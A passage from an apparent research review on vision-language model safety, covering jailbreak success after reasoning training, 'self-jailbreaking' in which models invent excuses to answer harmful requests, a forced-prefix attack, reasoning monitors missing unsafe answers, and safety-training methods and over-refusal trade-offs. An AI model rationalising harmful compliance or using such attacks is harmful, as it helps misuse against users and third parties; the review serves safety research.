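In the earlier example of the bleach and ammonia bottles, a model that mistakes the ammonia for distilled water may approve the mixture, even though it would have given a warning if asked about bleach and ammonia in text. A model that reads both labels correctly can still fail to connect them with the danger of mixing the two.

If a model gives a safe answer only when it reads the labels and then recognises the risk, its chance of doing so is

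$$P(\text{safe}) = P(\text{reads the labels}) \times P(\text{warns} \mid \text{reads the labels})$$

If a model reads an image correctly 80% of the time and, when it does, judges the request correctly 60% of the time, it gives a safe answer 48% of the time. Perfect reading would raise this to 60%, and perfect judgement would raise it to 80%.

Replacing the picture with a written description is one way to separate the two problems. *Think in Safety* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this for eight open models, using captions from Qwen2.5-VL-72B. On SIUO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's share of safe answers rose from 29.9% to 38.1%, but Llama-3.2-Vision-11B's fell from 37.1% to 22.5%. Across the eight models, the share fell by an average of 0.4 points, and none scored above 38.1% with captions.

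Hu and colleagues tried the same on 200 VLSBench cases. Captions raised Qwen2-VL-7B's share of safe answers from 16.0% to 22.5% but lowered InternVL2.5-8B's from 17.0% to 11.5%. The text-only Llama-3.1-8B reached 33.5% with captions.

Most of the failures therefore remained when the models had a description of the image, which suggests that judgement was the larger problem on these tests. But some of the remaining failures could still come from missing information, because a caption such as "two bottles of cleaning product" would leave out the detail that matters. A model may also refuse more readily when the danger appears in words, so an improvement with captions does not prove that it had misread the picture.

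Hu and colleagues also tested an instruction to consider safety. On 500 cases from VLSBench, it raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of safe answers from 6.6% to 44.5%. The instruction gave no information about the pictures, so the model may already have had enough visual information to recognise many of the dangers. It may also have started adding warnings indiscriminately, and the test has no harmless pairs to check for this.

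A more direct test would be to ask the same model what the labels say and, separately, whether the mixture is safe. If only the second answer is wrong, the failure is one of judgement. How often each kind of failure occurs would also depend on the pictures. A small or blurred warning label is harder to make out than a rooftop, especially for a model that preference training has made worse at reading damaged documents.

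### What happens after reasoning training

Lou and colleagues also measured how safety changes when developers train a model to reason at length before answering. They tested 11 reasoning models and could compare seven with the models they were trained from. Three of their five tests used jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model do what its safety training forbids. The other two, SIUO and MSSBench, tested whether models notice danger in inputs that are not jailbreaks.

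On the jailbreak tests, attack success rose by an average of 11.5 percentage points. The paper writes this as "11.53%", but it is the mean of the 21 differences in its results, not a relative increase. Safe answers on SIUO fell by an average of 2.5 points, and MSSBench scores rose by 0.1 points. Every model scored between 48% and 58% on MSSBench, so that test shows little difference between them.

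| Reasoning model | Starting model | Average change in attack success, in points | Change in safe answers on SIUO, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | +30.2 | −10.2 |
| Mulberry-Llama | Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | +15.1 | +0.6 |
| R1-Onevision | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +12.6 | −12.6 |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking | Kimi-VL | +10.6 | +10.9 |
| LlamaV-o1 | Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | +9.0 | −3.2 |
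| LMM-R1 | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +3.9 | −3.0 |
| MM-Eureka | InternVL2.5-8B | −0.6 | 0.0 |

The models vary widely around the average. Three of them started from Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, yet their attack success rose by between 9 and 30 points, so the result depends heavily on how developers carry out the training. Lou and colleagues suggest that long reasoning can help a model notice hidden risks. Kimi-VL-Thinking's gain on SIUO fits this, but R1-Onevision's loss was slightly larger.

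Two closed reasoning models from early 2025 also differed widely. On JailBreaKV, one of the jailbreak tests, attacks succeeded 50.4% of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and 0.5% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking. A reasoning model can therefore resist most attacks of one kind, although attacks on Claude succeeded about a third of the time on the other two tests. Lou and colleagues had no versions of either model from before reasoning training, so they could not measure what that training changed.

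*SafeMLRM* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect. The attack success rate rose 31.3 points, from 28.2% for the starting models to 59.5% for the reasoning models. The abstract gives the increase as 37.44%, but the paper does not show how that number was calculated. GPT-4o-mini also rated the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 5. The table shows its average ratings across ten MM-SafetyBench scenarios, for plain harmful requests in text and for attacks that use images.

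| Reasoning model | Plain requests, before → after reasoning training | Image attacks, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 1.5 → 3.6 | 3.6 → 4.2 |
| MM-Eureka-Qwen | 1.5 → 3.2 | 3.6 → 3.9 |
| Mulberry-Qwen2-VL | 1.2 → 3.3 | 3.9 → 4.3 |
| Mulberry-LLaVA | 1.7 → 3.4 | 3.8 → 3.7 |
| Mulberry-Llama | 2.3 → 2.0 | 2.5 → 3.4 |

For four of the five models, safety fell most on plain requests. After reasoning training, R1-Onevision's answers to plain requests were as harmful as its starting model's answers under attack. The attacks already worked well on most of the starting models, so harmfulness ratings under attack had less room to rise. This may also be why Lou and colleagues, who measured jailbreaking only with attacks, found a smaller average effect.

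Rule-based reinforcement learning may not be safer than other kinds of reasoning training. In Lou and colleagues' tests, attack success changed least for MM-Eureka and LMM-R1, both trained this way. But Fang and colleagues tested a version of MM-Eureka built on Qwen2.5-VL and found that its answers to plain requests had become much more harmful.

*SafeMLRM* also reports a 25-fold rise in attack success for requests about illegal activity. This figure comes from one comparison, in which the rate rose from under 3% for Qwen2.5-VL to over 50% for R1-Onevision. Other scenarios had little room to get worse, since Qwen2.5-VL's answers to plain requests for financial advice already had a harm rating of 4.04, compared with 0.04 for illegal activity. Many people would not count ordinary financial advice as a safety failure, so an average over all the scenarios mixes very different kinds of harm.

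### Why reasoning training has this effect

The simplest explanation is forgetting, in which training on mathematics and code changes the weights that produced refusals and nothing in the new data restores them. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) propose another explanation. They gave 313 harmful requests to text-only models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time before reasoning training on harmless material, and between 60% and 95% of the time afterwards.

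Yong and Bach found that the models often identified a request as harmful and then produced an excuse for answering it. For example, a model might assume that someone asking how to steal credit card details was a security professional testing a shop's defences, although the user had not said so. Yong and Bach call this "self-jailbreaking" because the excuses resemble those that people use to get round refusals. Such excuses appeared in 20% to 60% of the successful cases, depending on the model.

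To test whether the excuses had an effect, the researchers stopped one model at each excuse in 102 cases and made it rewrite the sentence until it no longer contained one. They used the model's internal activations to measure its tendency to comply and how harmful it takes the request to be. The excuses raised the compliance measure by 3.1 and lowered the harmfulness measure by 2.9, while the rewritten sentences changed both by 0.2 or less. Raising the harmfulness measure again after an excuse also led to more refusals. This is good causal evidence that the excuses affect refusals, at least in that model.

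They cannot be the whole explanation, because at least 40% of the harmful answers came without one. The same model also had a much stronger tendency to comply than the model it was trained from by the end of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning. Like visual fine-tuning, reasoning training seems to make a model more likely to answer in general.

Evidence is mixed on whether unsafe reasoning leads multimodal models to unsafe answers. Fang and colleagues report that 93.7% of unsafe answers from three models followed unsafe reasoning. But when Lou and colleagues tested five models on one set of image attacks, between 36% and 66% of the unsafe answers followed reasoning that a judge had rated safe.

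Yong and Bach argue against simple forgetting because the trained models, when asked directly, still labelled 95% to 99% of the harmful requests unsafe. But every request tested was harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. A model can also stop refusing requests it still recognises as harmful, so the result rules out a loss of knowledge more convincingly than a loss of the habit of refusing.

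A third possibility is that reasoning models are better at carrying out harmful requests. This could affect Fang and colleagues' figures, because they counted an attack as successful only if the answer had a harm rating of 4 or 5. A more detailed answer could reach that threshold even if the model refused just as often. Greater ability cannot explain Yong and Bach's results, because they also counted mostly unhelpful answers that contained a single useful detail. The starting models could have produced such answers but did so less than 5% of the time, so the main change was that the models became more likely to comply. Greater ability may still make the answers more dangerous once a model stops refusing.

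Reasoning training may not have to weaken refusals. Yong and Bach point out that developers of open research models often train them to reason without including any safety data. One model they studied, s1.1-7B, learned from 1,000 examples of science, mathematics and puzzles, then gave harmful answers to 80% of the requests. Adding 50 safety examples to the same training largely prevented this.

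## What do preference optimisation and reinforcement learning add for safety, and what do they cost?

Developers can use preference pairs, supervised examples and reinforcement learning to teach a vision-language model to refuse harmful requests about images. All three reduce harmful answers in published tests, sometimes to almost none. The drawbacks are harder to establish, because most studies measure how often the model gives harmful answers, and few count the harmless requests it now refuses.

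### Preference pairs about harmful images

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built about 100,000 preference pairs for safety training in *SPA-VL*. They collected images covering 53 kinds of harm and had Google's Gemini write an easy question, a harder question and a statement for each image. Gemini tends not to produce harmful text, so they used a jailbreak to get the harder prompts. Twelve models supplied the answers. GPT-4V compared each pair twice, with the order swapped, and chose the better answer for harmlessness and helpfulness together.

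The table shows how LLaVA-1.5-7B performed after DPO training on different numbers of preference pairs. HarmEval is the paper's own test of 265 questions, and the last column gives the model's helpfulness score on a set of requests from Anthropic.

| Training pairs | Attack success (MM-SafetyBench) | Unsafe answers (HarmEval) | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.9% | 43.4% | 51.0 |
| 1,000 | 18.8% | 26.0% | 58.5 |
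| 5,000 | 4.5% | 1.9% | 64.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 0.4% | 63.0 |
| 30,000 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.5 |
| 90,000 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 70.0 |

Most of the improvement came between 1,000 and 5,000 pairs. PPO, which trains against a reward model, needed more data to reach a similar attack success rate, 0.45% at 90,000 pairs. For comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a frontier model of the time, scored 0% on MM-SafetyBench and 1.9% on HarmEval.

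DPO worked even though a safety classifier flagged 11.7% of the chosen answers as unsafe, compared with 42.2% of the rejected ones. Training the model to imitate the chosen answers would have taught it to copy the unsafe ones too.

The pairs have to include bad answers as well as good ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training on about 10,000 pairs at a time, then sending harmful text requests that ended by telling the model to begin with "Absolutely, here's". The attack worked 65.4% of the time when the training answers came only from the three safest models and 60.8% when they came only from the five least safe. With answers from all 12 models, it worked 6.5% of the time.

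The rising helpfulness score doesn't show that over-refusal stayed low, because the score doesn't count refusals of harmless requests and GPT-4's judgements were based on safety as well as helpfulness.

The near-zero attack rates also depend on the test and the training method. After Lou and colleagues fine-tuned the reasoning model R1-Onevision on SPA-VL data, attacks on MM-SafetyBench still succeeded 35.3% of the time, down from 79.6%. They used supervised fine-tuning instead of DPO, on a model that reasoning training had already made less safe.

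### Separate scores for help and harm

A single preference forces the judge to weigh two things at once. A blunt refusal is safe but unhelpful, while a detailed answer may be helpful and dangerous. *Safe RLHF* (2023) separated the two for text models. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, applied the same idea to images, with a reward model $R$ that scores helpfulness and a cost model $C$ that scores harm. A positive cost means that the answer is harmful. The goal is

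$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x, v, y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x, v, y) \le 0$$

for every prompt and answer. In practice, training works with the average reward $J_R$ and the average cost $J_C$, and combines them with a multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\min_{\theta}\, \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big], \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}\big(\lambda + \alpha\,(J_C(\theta) - b),\; 0,\; \lambda_{\max}\big)$$

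The limit on average cost is $b$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. When the average cost exceeds the limit, $J_C - b$ is positive and $\lambda$ rises, so the next update penalises harm more heavily. With $b = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, an average cost of 0.5 raises $\lambda$ by 0.05. When the average cost is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls and training can give more weight to helpfulness.

Suppose a user photographs a neighbour's front door and asks how to open the lock. Step-by-step instructions have a reward of 2 and a cost of 1. Declining but suggesting a locksmith has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. Each answer's combined score is its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the instructions score higher, 1.8 to 1.2, but at $\lambda = 1$, the locksmith suggestion scores higher, 2 to 1. A bare refusal, with a reward of 0 and a cost of −1, always scores one point less than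 the locksmith suggestion, so the method never favours it over a more useful refusal.

In Ji and colleagues' training run, $\lambda$ rose quickly to its ceiling and stayed there while unsafe answers became rarer. It then oscillated as the model tried to be more helpful without breaking the safety limit, and finally fell to zero. Without the ceiling, training could collapse. Keeping $\lambda$ fixed also worked badly, because the results depended heavily on the value chosen and in extreme cases the model produced gibberish.

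Limiting the average cost across answers, instead of the cost of every answer, weakens the guarantee. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explicitly writes the text version of the constraint as a limit on expected cost. Nine harmless answers with a cost of −1 each and one very harmful answer with a cost of 5 have an average cost of −0.4, which meets a limit of zero.

The cost model also makes mistakes. Trained on 30,000 pairs, it correctly classified answers as safe or unsafe 89.7% of the time and picked the safer of two answers 80.4% of the time. Harm was harder to learn than helpfulness. With 5,000 pairs, the reward model was 82.2% accurate, while the cost model was barely better than guessing, at 54.5%.

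Ji and colleagues tested three models with 7 billion parameters on five sets of questions. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the original model's, so a win rate of 50% means no change. All three trained models won more than half of the comparisons on both safety and helpfulness in every set. Qwen2-VL-7B won 60% to 78% of the comparisons on safety and 58% to 87% on helpfulness.

Safe RLHF-V, which balances safety and helpfulness, gives up a lot of safety compared with training for safety alone. On the researchers' own test set, LLaVA-1.5-7B won 95.7% of the safety comparisons after PPO with only the safety preferences, 57.9% after Safe RLHF-V, and 23.5% after DPO with only the helpfulness preferences.

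The abstract claims improvements of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness. The helpfulness figure matches the relative increase from a 50% win rate to LLaVA-1.6-7B's average of 67.1%. Neither figure measures a reduction in the number of harmful answers. A win rate also can't show how many answers remain harmful, because the safer of two harmful answers still wins.

Ji and colleagues collected the BeaverTails-V dataset partly because they thought the images in SPA-VL made too little difference. Adding the image raised Qwen2-VL-7B's attack success rate from 4.0% to 10.8% on SPA-VL and from 3.6% to 27.6% on BeaverTails-V. But the increases were similar for LLaVA-1.5-7B, at 18.8 and 21.6 points, so how much a dataset's images matter depends partly on the model.

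### Examples that reason about safety

Lou and colleagues tried to fix safety problems in reasoning models with supervised fine-tuning on examples in which reasoning about safety comes before the answer. Their dataset, TiS ("Think in Safety"), reuses questions from VLGuard and SPA-VL. Qwen2.5-VL-72B described each image, and the text model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning and the answer, following explicit safety guidelines. Another model and human annotators then filtered the results.

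The table compares R1-Onevision after training on different datasets. FigStep is a set of 500 harmful requests, each shown as a picture of an empty numbered list that the model has to fill in. The first two numeric columns give attack success, so lower is better.

| Training data | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | Safe answers (SIUO) | MSSBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2% | 79.6% | 17.3% | 48.9% |
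| VLGuard | 36.6% | 27.2% | 45.5% | 63.9% |
| SPA-VL | 30.0% | 35.3% | 42.5% | 63.6% |
| TiS, answers only | 20.8% | 16.4% | 63.5% | 63.9% |
| TiS, reasoning and answers | 15.8% | 21.8% | 71.3% | 66.3% |

TiS gave the best results, but for R1-Onevision the answers alone, without the reasoning, produced 51 of the 56 points gained on FigStep. They also did better than answers with reasoning on MM-SafetyBench, where longer reasoning sometimes led the model to treat a harmful request as neutral. Reasoning mattered more for LLaVA-CoT, whose FigStep rate fell from 84.8% to 28.6% with answers alone and to 12.2% with both. The answer-only version also tended to reply with only an apology.

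MSSBench is the most useful column for judging whether training made the models overcautious. It includes safe situations as well as dangerous ones, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. R1-Onevision gained 17 points there, compared with 54 on SIUO, where every case calls for caution. LLaVA-CoT gained 7.5 points on MSSBench and 48 on SIUO. The models got better at telling safe situations from dangerous ones, but part of the SIUO gain probably comes from the models being more cautious in general.

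Safe reasoning did not always lead to a safe answer. After training, 15.8% of R1-Onevision's FigStep answers were unsafe, and nearly all of them followed reasoning that the judge had rated safe. A monitor that checks only the reasoning would miss those answers.

### Reinforcement learning with safety rewards

Imitation shows the model someone else's safe answers, whereas reinforcement learning can correct its own. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SaFeR-VLM*, applied GRPO to about 10,000 image questions, taken largely from SPA-VL and BeaverTails-V. They selected questions on which seven models had given answers of middling quality that varied a lot. Training then works as follows:

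1. The model writes several answers to each question.
2. A judge model checks whether each answer is safe. If it is, the judge scores its reasoning and its final answer from 1 to 10.
3. If an answer is unsafe, the model explains what was wrong and writes a corrected version, and the judge scores that instead.
4. GRPO reinforces the answers and corrections that score above the group's average.

The judge also penalises visual errors. It caps both scores at 4 out of 10 for a hallucination and deducts 2 to 4 points for vague references to the image. So if the judge detects the mistake, a safe answer based on something that isn't in the image can't earn a high score.

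The corrections could lead GRPO to discourage answers that are safe at the first attempt. Suppose that two of four answers are safe at the first attempt and each has a total score of 1.4 (after rescaling), while the other two are unsafe but their corrections each score 1.8. The group's average is 1.6, so the safe first attempts get an advantage of −1 and the corrections get +1. The update also leaves out the original unsafe answers, so it does not directly make them less likely.

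Yi and colleagues report that the 3-billion-parameter version of SaFeR-VLM averaged 70.1 for safety and 79.0 for helpfulness across six benchmarks, while the 7-billion version averaged 81.9 and 84.5. The larger version beat GPT-5-mini by 6.5 points on safety and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 16.8. Those two are the smaller, cheaper models of their families, and the comparison favours SaFeR-VLM because two of the six benchmarks come from the datasets that supplied its training questions. Even so, these commercial models from 2025 left considerable room for improvement on image safety tests.

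A simpler reward would be 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) tested this on text-only reasoning models and found that GRPO can run out of useful groups, meaning those with both safe and unsafe answers, while the models still behave unsafely. Very hard mathematics problems cause a similar shortage of mixed groups. Scores from 1 to 10, like those in SaFeR-VLM, produce fewer ties.

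The most detailed attempt to protect other abilities during safety training is also text-only. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. On harmful prompts, they rewarded the model for four things: assessing the prompt's danger in its reasoning, keeping harmful content out of both reasoning and answer, making the two consistent, and offering safe, constructive advice. They also trained on mathematics, coding and harmless requests.

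Safety training and reasoning training can pull the same parameters in opposite directions. Let $g_s$ and $g_r$ be their gradients. When the two conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, SAVeR² removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s \cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

Suppose a model has two parameters, with reasoning gradient $g_r = (1, 0)$ and safety gradient $g_s = (-1, 2)$. Their dot product is −1, so the corrected safety gradient is $(0, 2)$. The correction removes the conflict with reasoning on the first parameter and leaves the safety gradient on the second unchanged.

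Sun and colleagues say this eliminates the loss of reasoning ability, but their derivation ignores effects proportional to the square of the step size, so small losses could still add up over many steps. The method also protects only what $g_r$ measures. For a vision-language model, developers would have to include image tasks in $g_r$, or safety training could still damage skills such as reading documents.

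### Repairs that leave the model unchanged

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeThink, a method that intervenes while the model reasons and doesn't change its weights. SafeThink uses a separate safety model to score each reasoning step. If the score falls below a threshold, SafeThink rejects the step, inserts the words "Wait, think safely" and has the model continue from there.

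On the Hades test, which hides harmful content in images, attacks succeeded 19.1% of the time against Qwen2.5-VL and 69.1% of the time against R1-Onevision, the reasoning model built from it. SafeThink lowered R1-Onevision's rate to 5.7%. It usually needed to intervene only in the first one to three reasoning steps.

After reasoning training, the models could apparently still respond safely but almost never did so under attack. When Ghosal and colleagues sampled up to 20 possible next steps without the inserted words, even the safest stayed below the threshold on average. With the words, two samples were enough to reach it. "Wait, think again" did not work, so the pause alone was not responsible.

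In a comparison with other defences, SafeThink reduced average attack success from 44.0% to 5.3%, while accuracy on MathVista's visual mathematics questions stayed at 63.5%. Preventing the model from reasoning at all gave 31.1% attack success and 54.4% accuracy. SafeThink added between 0.1 and 0.6 seconds per answer. The attack success figure for SafeThink is probably somewhat favourable, because Ghosal and colleagues chose the inserted words using 500 examples from the same four attack benchmarks. Mathematics questions also rarely trigger a safety monitor, so unchanged accuracy on them is weak evidence of how SafeThink affects harmless requests that sound dangerous.

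In *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) first gave a model that uses image tools a harmless visual puzzle. The model used a tool to process the puzzle's image and received an image back. The researchers then gave it a harmful request from MM-SafetyBench. Surprisingly, this lowered attack success by around 30% on average compared with asking the harmful question directly.

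| Model | Direct question | After using an image tool | After a harmless text-only turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.2% | 22.3% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 42.6% | 28.2% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 36.1% | 23.8% | 38.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 45.0% | 21.8% | 44.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 42.1% | 23.3% | 43.1% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 41.6% | 34.7% | 44.1% |
| Pixtral-Large | 54.0% | 39.1% | 51.0% |

The model did not become safer by examining the harmful image more closely, because the tool never processed that image. The content of the returned image also made little difference. Qwen3-VL-235B's rate was 25.7% when a blank or noisy image replaced it and 26.2% when an unsafe-looking one did. An earlier text-only turn had little effect.

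Tian, Hu and colleagues suggest that calling the tool puts the model in an internal state where it refuses more readily. In Qwen3-VL-8B without the tool, adding an activation pattern associated with safe answers lowered the attack success rate from 36.6% to 23.8%. Subtracting the same pattern after tool use raised the rate from 24.8% to 31.7%. These results at least partly support the explanation, but only for one model.

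Adding tool calls as a defence would be premature. The test used 202 questions and one AI judge, more than a fifth of the attacks still worked on each model, and the study did not count wrong refusals. Tools also create a new risk, because an attacker can plant instructions in the images or text that a tool returns.

### How many wrong refusals is a prevented harm worth?

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful. Safety training cuts the share of harmful requests it complies with from 40% to 10% and raises the share of harmless requests it refuses from 2% to 6%. The training prevents 3 harmful answers and adds about 40 wrong refusals, or about 13 for each harmful answer prevented. If 100 of the 1,000 requests were harmful, the same training would prevent 30 harmful answers and add 36 wrong refusals.

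Whether a safety gain justifies more wrong refusals depends on how serious the prevented harm is and how much harm a wrong refusal does. Irritating forty users is acceptable if it prevents detailed help with a bomb, but hard to justify if it prevents only three rude jokes. Someone wrongly refused an answer about a kitchen knife can rephrase the question, but someone who photographs a pill bottle after a suspected overdose may not have time.

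An attacker's chance of success also depends on how many times they try. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, an attacker who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the success rate per attempt then protects people much better from casual misuse than from a determined attacker. Ghosal and colleagues partly allowed for this by counting an attack as successful if any of three responses was harmful.

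To make this calculation for a real model, a developer needs its over-refusal rate on images, which most of the repair studies don't report. Tests such as MOSSBench and DUAL-Bench measure it, but none of the image studies in this section uses either as a main benchmark. Researchers pay more attention to over-refusal in text-only work, where *SAVeR²* and *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* both report low rates alongside their safety gains.

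The one direct measurement of wrongly blocked image answers is for a filter rather than a trained model. Ji and colleagues built Beaver-Guard-V to check a model's answers and have the model rewrite unsafe ones. The best version wrongly flagged 20% of safe answers and a simpler version 47%, compared with 71% for Llama Guard 3 Vision, an existing filter from Meta. The test answers came from questions designed around harmful topics, so the rates for ordinary photographs should be much lower.

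### Does training against hallucination make a model safer?

It should help when the model misreads a detail that signals danger, such as the label on the ammonia bottle, but not when the model reads the picture correctly and misjudges the risk.

The *Safe RLHF-V* experiments provide rare evidence of how training against hallucination affects safety, because two of the comparison methods, RLHF-V and LLaVA-RLHF, were designed to reduce hallucination. After RLHF-V training, LLaVA-1.5-7B won an average of 47% of safety comparisons with its original version, and Qwen2-VL-7B won 43%. After LLaVA-RLHF training, LLaVA-1.5-7B won an average of 49%. Assuming these baselines kept their original hallucination data, the training did not make the models safer overall and may have made Qwen2-VL slightly less safe.

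After RLHF-V training, LLaVA-1.5-7B won only 31% of the safety comparisons on VLSBench, and Qwen2-VL-7B won 39%. These results are the most surprising because the danger in VLSBench is in the picture, so better visual grounding should help most there. One possible reason is that RLHF-V trains models to give shorter answers, which may leave out warnings. LLaVA-1.5-7B's helpfulness win rate on the same test was only 14%, which fits this explanation.

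There is less evidence about the reverse effect, that of safety training on hallucination. In the VLSBench study, safety fine-tuning greatly reduced Qwen2-VL-7B's general visual ability. SaFeR-VLM penalises hallucinations and unsafe answers in the same reward, but all six of its main benchmarks test safety, so its results don't show whether the model also invents fewer objects.
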